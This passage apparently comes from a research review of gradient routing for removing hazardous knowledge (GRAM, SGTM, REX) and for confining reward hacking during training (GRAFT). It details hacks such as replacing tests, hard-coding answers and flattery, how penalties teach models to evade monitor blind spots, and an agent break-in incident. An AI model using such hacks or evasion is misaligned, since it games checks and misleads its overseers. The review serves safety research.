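LoRA performs worse than GRAM when a developer combines domains. With all four GRAM modules on, virology performance was the same as with the virology module alone. With all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell in every category. GRAM had never trained with all its modules on at once, and Roland and colleagues do not know why they combine so well. Turning each of the four modules on or off allows 16 versions of a model, but the results cover only six (no modules, each module alone, and all four). Filtering would require a separate model for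 each version, so the potential savings grow quickly with the number of modules. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to control separately, which would require 65,536 filtered models.

LoRA branching also does worse than GRAM when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues tested 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels removed. LoRA branching scored 0.85 on removed domains, the same as filtering, because both methods treated unlabeled text as general. GRAM scored 0.60 on those domains, but its score on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99).

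That result has caveats. Good performance required a slightly smaller core than usual and modules about an eighth of their usual relative size. The researchers also tested only the version with every module off, so we don't know whether the model still performs well in a domain whose module stays on when half of that domain's labels are missing. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might catch almost every paper with "virus" in the title and miss most papers that describe the same techniques in gene therapy terms. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

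A reader of the forum post predicted that with complete labels, the choice would come down to performance, and filtering would probably perform better. The drop in general knowledge under SGTM supports that prediction, but GRAM's results suggest that the performance gap can be small.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM and LoRA branching gave results close to filtering's at every size. For all three methods, the score on removed domains fell as the models grew, both before and after relearning. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they summed gradients across small batches.

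The improvement is measured against a baseline of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. The largest run used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so a large model that performs well below its baseline on virology may still contain more virology knowledge than a small model trained on all the data.

Resistance to relearning also grew with model size partly because the test gave the attacker the same amount of data, about half a million tokens per domain, at every size. That was about a fifth of the virology text the smallest baseline was trained on, but only about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on. An attacker whose resources grew with the model would presumably do better.

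### Filtering is not the ceiling

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* that a model can resist relearning for longer than a filtered model, which these comparisons treat as the best a developer could hope for. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, each model had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

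With 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, a filtered model with RMU also applied needed 0.15 million, and the DETER model needed 2.09 million. DETER's advantage over filtering grew from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1 billion. General loss hardly changed, but the model became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

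Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, so an attacker could still undo the suppression with little training. It is also far below the 85 million tokens that a filtered model needed in the SGTM study, probably because Glarou and Jaggi's baseline was trained on web pages rather than PubMed, so a little fine-tuning on the style of the papers was enough to catch up with it. Token counts from different relearning tests are therefore not comparable. DETER also differs from routing in that it grades behavior and leaves nothing for a developer to switch back on.

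### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch, and both were tested by measuring loss on fairly small models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar idea on already trained models with up to 35 billion parameters and tested them with exam questions. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token.

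REX copies the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while ordinary text updates only the original experts and runs with the copies switched off. The researchers then remove the copies and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. "After" means after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excludes life-science material.

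| Model | Original | REX before → after | RMU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

Putting the copies back into Qwen3.5 before fine-tuning raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so the removable experts do control access to the knowledge in that model. The evidence is weaker for Intern-S2, where removing the copies lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3% and the RMU step accounted for the rest of the drop. Intern-S2 also regained the most, as expected if RMU had mainly suppressed the knowledge that was left.

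The two methods went through fine-tuning differently. Jin and colleagues restored the copies before fine-tuning, let them absorb updates related to hazardous topics, and removed them again before testing. This is sensible for a developer's own post-training, and it partly answers whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would erode the separation, which Roland and colleagues leave open. It does not represent an outsider fine-tuning the released model, which no longer has the copies, so any hazardous knowledge it regains would go into weights that stay in the model.

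### Neighboring subjects and supplied knowledge

The first limit Roland and colleagues list is that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one if both rely on the same computations. The damage from removing knowledge tends to fall on neighboring subjects. Removing biology with SGTM lowered the score on medicine, chemistry and environmental science to 0.62. In the REX models, biology and health made up 15% of the questions on a broad exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost accuracy.

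Entanglement depends partly on how a model is trained. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for a different share of each run, from none to all. They kept the forget parameters and then tried to remove biology with three ordinary unlearning methods. SGTM had moved the models' representations of biology away from those of other subjects. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model trained without SGTM under two of the methods. Under the third, the benefit was smaller and within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too, but they held the data and the unlearning methods fixed, which earlier studies had not done.

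Roland and colleagues expect GRAM to add complexity that developers of the largest models may not want. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

Removing knowledge also does not prevent a user from supplying it. Someone could paste virology papers into the prompt and ask the model to work from them, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering. On LessWrong, a reader of the summary by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that an attacker would at least have to provide a lot of material, and that the developer of a closed model could watch for it. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor this, because users run the models on their own computers.

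## Can routing confine reward hacking during training?

In the 2024 paper that introduced gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues also tested it on behavior. They trained a small agent to move around a five-by-five grid with two target squares, a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but information about which square it had reached was only sometimes available during training.

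### Diamonds and ghosts

At the start of each episode, each of the two target squares came under oversight with a fixed probability. If the agent reached a square under oversight, the training process could identify that square. Otherwise, it could detect only that the agent had reached one of the two. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could behave well there and badly elsewhere.

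The network had two modules, one for each kind of square, and a gate that set how much each module contributed to the next move. Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. If the square was under oversight, the update changed only the matching module, and a separate loss trained the gate to favor that module. Otherwise, both modules and the gate trained as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the diamond module was active.

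A second agent had a single module and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to visit nearby ghosts that were not under oversight. A third agent trained only on episodes with full labels. When the chance of oversight was below 40%, it never learned to go straight to the diamond, however long it trained. The routed agent did fairly well with only 1% oversight, and with 5% it did as well as the other two agents did with 30%.

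With 10% oversight, the routed agent's best score was still about 0.2 lower than that of an ideal baseline, which trained on a random tenth of the episodes but could identify every square it reached. The routed agent almost never headed for a ghost, but it would walk into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting the ghost module had removed the agent's attraction to ghosts without giving it a reason to avoid them. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to avoid cheating may need to do more than remove its tendency to cheat.

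Cloud and colleagues also point out that the remaining module has to act sensibly by itself. If one module controls an agent in some situations and a second controls it in others, deleting the second leaves the first to handle situations it never handled during training. They expect this to be the main difficulty in removing dispositions, whereas for capabilities they expect it to be entanglement. A grid with two clearly different destinations isn't a hard test of either problem. Even there, routing relied on the gate to keep the modules different. When the researchers fixed the gate to mix the modules equally, the modules specialized early in training, but on average the difference between them later faded.

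### Why a penalty teaches evasion

The second agent's behavior has a simple explanation, which also applies to language models. Suppose a coding model gets an average reward of 0.6 for honest work, because some problems are too hard for it, and a reward of 1 for any hack. A monitor flags some of the hacks, and each flag subtracts 1 from the reward.

| Strategy | Average reward with a penalty | Average reward under routing |
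|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A hack that the monitor flags | 0 | 1 |
| A hack that the monitor misses | 1 | 1 |

When flagged hacks are penalized, a model earns the most reward from hacks that the monitor misses. Under routing, flagged and unflagged hacks earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor, although both kinds of hack still earn more than honest work.

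A penalty can work if the monitor's errors are random. In that case, by Baum's rule, hacking increases expected reward here only if the monitor catches fewer than 40% of hacks. But a monitor that catches 70% of hacks overall may catch some kinds every time and others never, and training will then favor the kinds it never catches.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found this difference in practice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with penalties from two kinds of realistic monitor, judge models and probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations). In most runs on a coding task, the model still learned to hack. When the monitor was a judge model, the hacks more often came with reassuring explanations or printed test results. Artificial monitors with random errors worked as well as or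 better than realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

The same study also found that penalties can work. In two further tasks, changes such as a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems greatly reduced hacking, in some cases to the level before training. With one pairing of task and monitor, most of the hacking still occurred. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalizing them. This stopped the model from changing its activations to get past a probe, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe had never recognized. Dropping a flagged attempt removes its reward, so unflagged hacks still have an advantage over flagged ones.

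### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) to use a monitor's flags without giving the model that incentive. They freeze the original model and add two adapters of equal size to every MLP block. The retain adapter is for wanted behavior, and the forget adapter is for hacking. Each training step has four parts:

1. *Attempt.* With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the usual reward function scores them.
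2. *Flag.* The monitor marks the attempts in which it detects a hack, without changing their rewards.
3. *Route.* A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters.
4. *Anchor.* With the forget adapter off, the model also practices in a separate environment, preferably one where hacking is impossible. Only the retain adapter learns from this.

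At the end of training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The double strength in the third part keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden reward. Because an unflagged attempt changes two adapters and a flagged attempt changes only one, the combined model would otherwise learn more from a successful unflagged hack than from an equally successful flagged one, and training would again favor evading the monitor.

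GRAFT also changes how reinforcement learning decides which attempts are good. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts: two flagged hacks that earn 1, an honest success that earns 1 and an honest failure that earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts score +0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two, and their total is negative, which Ward and colleagues found bad for the stability of the model without its forget adapter. GRAFT therefore averages over the unflagged attempts alone. That average is 0.5, and the honest attempts score +0.5 and −0.5. (GRPO then divides all the scores by the spread of the rewards.)

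In the researchers' tests, LoRA adapters separated the two behaviors less well than MLP adapters, probably because both LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, so an unflagged attempt tends to change both in the same way. MLP adapters each have their own neurons, which makes it easier for them to learn different things.

### Inoculation and steering

GRAFT is one of several methods that bring out an unwanted behavior during training and remove its cause afterward. Ward and colleagues compared it with three others.

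The simplest approach is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for that kind of program. The model could then fit the examples by following the instruction, without becoming more inclined to cheat unprompted. When tested without the instruction, it cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs without the added instruction.

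Prompts that drew out more of the behavior before training generally prevented more of it afterward. The method is therefore unreliable for behavior that a prompt cannot draw out, for example because the model refuses or lacks the skill. The behavior can also persist in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still behaved badly under some system prompts, including a harmless one.

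*Persona vectors* introduced preventative steering, which uses a steering vector instead of an instruction. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model therefore does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data. The developer removes the vector at deployment.

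The third method, the inoculation adapter, is the closest to GRAFT. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter only on the unwanted trait. They freeze it and train a second adapter on data that shows both wanted and unwanted traits, then discard the first. Across nine tests, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did but kept less of the wanted one, with wide margins of error. It also worked on traits that a prompt could not draw out. GRAFT's forget adapter, by contrast, starts empty and keeps learning throughout training.

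### A number game with editable tests

Ward and colleagues ran their largest reinforcement learning experiment with Qwen3-8B in an environment called Countdown-Code. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by adding 44, 19 and 35 to reach 98. It returns both a solution and the code that tests it, and it earns full reward if the solution passes that test.

The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor catches every case where the model replaces the test, but none of the other hacks. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to make the model try hacks more consistently, and it then hacked 4.7% of the time.

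Without intervention, reinforcement learning produced a model that replaced the test on most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and average performance on a version of the game without hacks fell far below its starting level. A penalty eliminated the test replacements, but the model then removed the number rule on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. The researchers also selected the best baseline model using only the reward and the rate of flagged hacks, the measurements a developer would have, and this led them to a penalty-trained model that hacked 28% of the time.

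With both GRAFT adapters on, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter cut hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the rate before reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved in the hack-free version rose from 60.2% to 79.2%, although the researchers elsewhere describe the gain as about 16 percentage points. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both had lower solve rates than GRAFT.

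Two control runs help show what caused the improvement. Training only in the anchor environment, a set of ordinary coding problems, taught no hacking but improved the game score only slightly. Training both adapters on every attempt, then deleting one, gave the same solve rate as GRAFT but left hacking at about 22%. Routing therefore accounts for most of the drop in hacking but not for the gain in skill. The second control is also a fairer comparison than inoculation prompting, because it used the same learning rate as GRAFT. Inoculation prompting used a rate three times as high, which the researchers had not tuned for it.

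GRAFT's advantage over the other methods depended on how often the model had the opportunity to hack. In a variant where hacking was impossible on half of the prompts, all the methods reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking too. The model could learn the game from those prompts even if it always hacked on the others.

### Does the forget adapter hold a habit or a trick?

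Ward and colleagues tested the trained model in two other coding environments with a similar file format, because a forget adapter that had learned only one way of editing one test file would provide little evidence about dispositions.

| Model | Hacks on LeetCode problems | Hacks on HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 39.6% | 8.7% |
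| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 9.9% | 1.2% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model with both adapters mostly hacked by writing the visible test's expected answers directly into its code. That hack isn't possible in the number game, because each prompt is a single problem with no hidden tests. The forget adapter had apparently learned something broader than the hacks it was trained on, and deleting the adapter removed that too.

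But the effect depended heavily on the format of the prompt. The hard-coding persisted in only one of five variants that looked less like the training environment. In the other four, the full model's hack rate was within about two percentage points of the starting model's, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter seems to produce several kinds of cheating, but mainly when the prompt resembles the training environment. A general willingness to cheat would probably have appeared in more of the variants.

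### Six small tasks with blind spots

In the number game, the model rarely tried the hacks that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, on six small tasks. In some of these tasks, unflagged hacks remained common throughout training.

| Task | What earns undeserved reward | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more than once | Repeats with other words between them |
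| Add two numbers | Adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other marks between entries |
| Answer questions about objects | The same four words | Answers where "indeed" is the only one |
| Answer questions about cities | The same four words | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer a particular person's questions about objects | Flattering words | Flattery without the word "beautiful" |

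In the first object task, for instance, "A banana is yellow" earns a reward of 1, while "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. The monitor flags only the version with "actually". Hacks earn extra reward on only half of the prompts, and the model can learn to tell which half.

The model trained with a penalty hacked almost entirely in ways that the monitor missed. Dropping the flagged answers gave the same result. With no intervention, or with two adapters but no routing, the model learned both flagged and unflagged hacks. The model trained with GRAFT also produced both kinds while the forget adapter was on, and showed no sign of learning which ones the monitor could detect. After the forget adapter was deleted, the model hacked less on average than every baseline and still did the tasks better than the untrained model.

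These tasks had no separate anchor environment, so the retain adapter practiced alone on the same task, with a penalty of 2 for flagged answers. This practice accounted for a fifth of the answers in each training step, so the monitor still graded the part of the model that the developer keeps, but less often than under an ordinary penalty. In a further test, the researchers used the prompts without hacks as anchors, with no penalty. The finished model did not hack, even with 16 ordinary examples for every anchor, but the researchers could not rule out that it had learned the task from the anchors rather than from the routed examples.

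GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty did, even when the monitors had only a 50%, 25% or 10% chance of flagging each hack they could recognize. It often also led to worse performance on the intended task.

Swapping the hacks that the monitor caught with the ones it missed caused a clear failure in the addition task, where the finished model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap made little difference in the city task and the second object task, which the researchers attribute to the large share of hacks that the monitor still caught there.

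The monitor caught about 19% of hacks at the start of training in the swapped addition task, but this doesn't fully explain the failure, because it caught only 20% in the first object task, where GRAFT worked. The likelier explanation is which hacks the model ends up learning. Ward and colleagues had adjusted the original tasks so that, without intervention, the model would settle on a high rate of hacks that the monitor caught. Swapping the sets probably left the monitor detecting hacks that the model was unlikely to learn. A developer using GRAFT would therefore need to find out in advance which hack the model is most likely to learn, and have a monitor that detects it.

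### Agents told to cheat

The third experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a much larger model and longer tasks. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models working through coding tasks at a computer terminal. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labeled a random 20% of those. With the labeled records removed, about 44% of the rest still contained hacks. A random 1% of the unlabeled records served as anchors, including any that contained hacks. Allowing hacks among the anchors is safer here than in reinforcement learning, because the set of records is fixed.

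The researchers tested each method on 99 new tasks with flawed grading and gave the model up to 64 turns per task. In one version of the test, a prompt told the model to look for ways to pass without doing the work.

| Model | Share of tasks hacked when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Untrained | About 30% |
| Trained only on honest records | About 30% |
| Two adapters, no routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

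GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest records, which stands in for a perfect filter. With 99 tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The gap between 0% and 80% is far too large to come from the choice of tasks. But the researchers trained only one model per method, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

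When the model was not instructed to cheat, as in ordinary use, this experiment shows no clear benefit from routing, meaning deciding which adapter learns from which record. Training on everything and dropping the labeled hacks were the only two methods that did not keep hacking below about 5% of tasks. The version with two adapters and no routing stayed below that level and also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

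Another surprise is that GRAFT hacked less than the untrained model. The original weights were frozen and the forget adapter was gone, so only the retain adapter could have caused the change. It may have learned to counteract the forget adapter. On an honest record, the forget adapter would make cheating too probable, so training would push both adapters to correct the error. The retain adapter's correction would remain after the developer deleted the forget adapter. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, GRAFT can produce a model that actively avoids the unwanted behavior, which the gridworld agent's training did not do.

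That may be more avoidance than a developer wants. The prompt described the task as authorized testing and told the model to stop and report if it found no way to cheat, but the GRAFT model tried to solve every task honestly. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this is a failure to follow instructions and may be undesirable in practice. A company might well ask a model to find holes in its tests before using them for training.

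### Why would unflagged hacks disappear?

GRAFT keeps flagged hacks out of the retain adapter by design. Unflagged hacks earn full reward and update both adapters, but they are still absent from the finished model. Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations for this.

The first explanation is that the model never explores the unflagged hacks. Once it has learned a flagged hack that earns full reward, it has little to gain from finding another. This fits the number game, where the hacks that the monitor missed never became common. It cannot explain the fine-tuning experiment, whose records were full of unlabeled hacks from the start, or the small tasks where unflagged hacks continued throughout training.

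If this is the whole explanation, routing offers limited protection, because the model had no reason to try the unflagged hacks during training but did not learn to avoid them. They might appear if a developer continued training without the forget adapter.

A second possibility is inoculation, as in the methods above. If the forget adapter already makes unflagged hacks likely, each one changes the retain adapter less. In supervised fine-tuning, the push toward the target token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the forget adapter raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the push is one-eighth as strong.

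The reduction is smaller in reinforcement learning because the model also produces likely hacks more often. With only two options, one of which always earns more, the average push is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls only from 0.16 to 0.09 for the same change. Inoculation could therefore contribute to all three experiments, but it probably works best in the third.

The last is absorption in the researchers' narrower sense, in which a smaller share of each update goes to the retain adapter. Their best evidence that GRAFT does more than ordinary inoculation comes from the third experiment, where it outperformed an inoculation adapter. But that adapter had trained only on the labeled hacks before the researchers froze it, while GRAFT's forget adapter also learned from the unlabeled ones. GRAFT may have done better because its forget adapter was a better-trained source of inoculation. Comparing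 GRAFT with an inoculation adapter trained on all the hacks would help settle the question.

All but the first explanation require the forget adapter to learn something from flagged hacks that also applies to unflagged ones. "Actually" and "indeed" serve the same function in a sentence, so learning one may well make the other more likely. Editing a test file and quietly solving an easier problem have less in common, so learning one may be less likely to encourage the other.

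### When a penalty is the better choice

GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, so any flaws that keep the reward from teaching good behavior remain. Ward and colleagues show this with a harder version of the sorting task, in which the model could not easily tell which prompts rewarded hacking. The model copied the list on every prompt, so it never produced a correctly sorted one. Routing could not help because the retain adapter had no good behavior to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

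GRAFT can also lose skills the model did learn, because honest attempts update both adapters. Anchor training is meant to prevent this, and half of the small tasks depended on it. In the number game, the model solved 77.8% of problems without anchors and 79.2% with them, and hacked 0.4% of the time without anchors and 1.6% with them. A developer may struggle to find an environment for anchor training that resembles the real work and offers no way to cheat.

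Training with GRAFT also means running a model that cheats freely until training ends. This does no harm in a sealed number game, but it could if the agent had access to a network. Wong and colleagues note that some people see unchecked reward hacking as one explanation for recent incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The experiments do not show how often routing would be better than penalties, because Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail. Their reinforcement learning monitors were simple rules, whereas a company would probably use a judge model, whose mistakes may be less regular. They also did not compare GRAFT with the improved monitors that Wong and colleagues describe. A developer could combine the two methods. With several monitors, some could set penalties while others guide the routing.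 With a single monitor, the mix of routing and penalties used in the small tasks is a possible compromise.

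## Where does judged behavior still enter these methods?

GRAFT keeps the monitor's flags out of the main reward, but someone still has to build the monitor, pick the settings and decide whether the finished model is good enough. The other methods involve similar decisions. The table shows where each method depends on a judgment, and whether that judgment is about the model's own behavior.

| Method | What sets the objective | What labels the examples | What chooses the location | What checks the result |
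|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact edits | A new answer for the model to give | The person who writes the edit | Causal tracing, or a trial of many layers | Answers to reworded and neighboring questions |
| Trait edits | Usually a contrast between text with and without the trait | People, a judge model or paired prompts | A score computed from weights, activations or gradients | Trait and ability benchmarks |
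| SGTM | Next-token prediction | A topic classifier | The developer, before training | Loss on each topic, before and after relearning |
| GRAM | Next-token prediction | The source of each document | The developer, before training | Loss on each topic, before and after relearning |
| GRAFT | The task's reward | A monitor that reads the model's attempts | The developer, before training | Rates of hacking and honest solutions |

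Fact edits involve the most direct judgment, because a person writes the exact answer the model should give. The choice of where to edit can also depend on the model's outputs. For example, Yang and colleagues chose one matrix for LocFT-BF after comparing edits at 160 locations.

With trait edits, a person or a judge model usually makes the judgment earlier, by sorting answers into toxic and harmless or truthful and false. Noël's sycophancy edit is an exception because it uses only the weights to choose a matrix and a direction. But only testing the model's answers can show that the direction is related to sycophancy.

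The labels for SGTM and GRAM describe documents that people wrote, not the model's behavior. Roland and colleagues could label a physics paper by its archive category. This works for knowledge because libraries and websites already sort text by topic, but no archive has a category for text that would make a model dishonest.

GRAFT depends most on judged behavior. In reinforcement learning, the reward still drives all the learning, and the monitor's flags only determine which adapter learns from an attempt. The fine-tuning experiment on terminal tasks replaced the reward with target texts, but a language model had judged which of those texts contained hacks. A second language model scored the finished model's attempts from 0 to 1, and Ward and colleagues counted a score of 0.8 or more as a hack. They had calibrated the scoring model on 19 known hacks and 150 labeled records.

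The version of GRAFT for the six small tasks also puts a penalty back into the reward for the 20% of attempts in which the retain adapter is trained alone. If that share rose to 100%, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty.

### Does routing escape Goodhart's law?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people or training processes start to optimize for it. Cloud and colleagues argue that mechanistic supervision avoids this problem because it leaves the reward unchanged, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor.

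The grid experiment with the diamond and the ghost shows why this could be valuable. Routing mostly produced the right behavior there, although Cloud and colleagues point out that no reward function could have specified it, because the agent could see which squares were under oversight.

The argument applies to the monitor but not to the reward. A model trained with GRAFT still exploits flaws in its reward function, and the method relies on deleting what the model learns by doing so.

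The flags also slightly affect GRAFT's learning signal. The algorithm scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for unflagged attempts at the same task. That average includes the attempt itself only if it is unflagged. With n unflagged attempts in a group, this multiplies their scores by 1 − 1/n, compared with leaving each attempt out of its own average. Their scores are halved when n is 2, and the model learns nothing from a lone unflagged attempt. But this weakens unflagged hacks relative to flagged ones, so it gives the model no reason to evade the monitor.

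A more serious problem affects the retain adapter, the part of the network that the developer keeps. In the main environment, it learns from unflagged hacks but never from flagged ones, just as it would if the developer had filtered the data. Training does not push the full model toward unflagged hacks over flagged ones, but the finished model is protected from unflagged hacks only if they are rare during training or the forget adapter absorbs most of what is learned from them. This protection failed when Ward and colleagues swapped the caught and missed hacks in the addition task. Cloud and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the full network during training, but it holds for the released model only if one of these conditions is met.

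### Choosing among finished models

Developers usually train several models and use test scores to choose among them, so the scores shape the final model even if they never enter a gradient. Cloud and colleagues say that their results are sensitive to which data they route, which region they route it to and how strong the masks are, so someone has to try several settings and keep the best. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT using the reward and the rate of flagged hacks.

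The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this kind of selection is much safer than training on the test. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that aims at what the developer intends, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer discards models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, and finding it takes between five and six models on average.

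Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training will probably find that change, so the chance that the model is aligned stays near 10%. The post acknowledges that this estimate is an intuition about how training behaves and doesn't follow from the setup. It also acknowledges that selection helps little when aligned models are rare and tests are weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

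A reader objected that training ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who ignores the failures and keeps trying until a model passes has only the original 10% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

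Candidates from a single editing or routing method are closer to this extreme than to independent draws. Edits at 160 places in one model share a target text, and routed models with different mask sizes share labels. If the labels miss a certain kind of hack, every candidate may have learned it. Weight edits add to the risk because each one takes so little compute. Few developers could complete 160 training runs, but 160 edits are feasible, and one may pass by luck.

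Developers also tend to keep the model with the best score, which is riskier than accepting the first one that passes. In the number game, Ward and colleagues chose the baseline with the highest reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks, and ended up with a penalty-trained model that hacked 28% of the time. This can happen because the score counts unflagged hacks as successes. For example, an honest model that solves 80% of problems scores 0.80, while a model that uses an unflagged hack on 28% of problems and honestly solves 80% of the rest scores 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.80, or about 0.86. The same score could lead a developer to pick the worst of several GRAFT runs. Ward and colleagues left GRAFT's models out of that comparison, so it doesn't show which method would have scored higher.

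Selection is still a far weaker pressure than training. Choosing among 160 candidates passes at most about seven bits of information (log₂ 160) from the test to the model. In the number game, the monitor checked more than 50,000 attempts, and under a penalty each verdict could change the weights. Selection can also only find a way of evading the test that a candidate already has, whereas training can build a new one.

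A reply to the forum post *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues against a sharp line between training and testing. Nearly everything in an ordinary training objective has some correlation with alignment, so developers already train on many imperfect measures of it. The reply argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are better kept for testing. That seems right for routing too. A developer with two monitors that have different blind spots could use one to supply the flags and keep the other out of the process until the final check.

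### Routing without labels on outputs

If a developer could sort attempts by what happens inside the model, nobody would have to judge each output during training. Ward and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post that tried this on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The task was a set of coding problems with a loophole that let the model write its own version of the function that runs the tests.

The blogger computed a steering vector for hacking from about 20 pairs of solutions, where one solution in each pair cheated and the other didn't. During training, attempts that aligned strongly with this vector updated only an adapter that the blogger later removed.

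The finished model hacked 0% of the time, compared with 32% without routing, but a direction made from pairs about vampires and werewolves also brought hacking down to 0%, and a random direction brought it to 9%. The blogger traced this to four ready-made hacks from another source, which were added to each early batch of about 32 attempts to save time. Those hacks looked different from everything the model wrote itself, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them.

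The blogger then tested the directions on attempts the model produced by itself. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and penalized false alarms more heavily than misses. No direction built without labels on the attempts scored above 0.45. When the blogger applied the method to the training gradients, the direction from the hand-written coding pairs scored 0.19 and the one from the vampire pairs scored 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the correct labels scored only 0.69, so better example pairs alone would not have fixed the problem.

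In a last experiment, the blogger dropped the routing, gave two adapters opposite starting points along the hacking direction, and then used ordinary training. With both adapters on, the model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Turning off the adapter that started on the hacking side lowered the rate by about 63%, to 0.195, and the model then solved about 17% of the problems.

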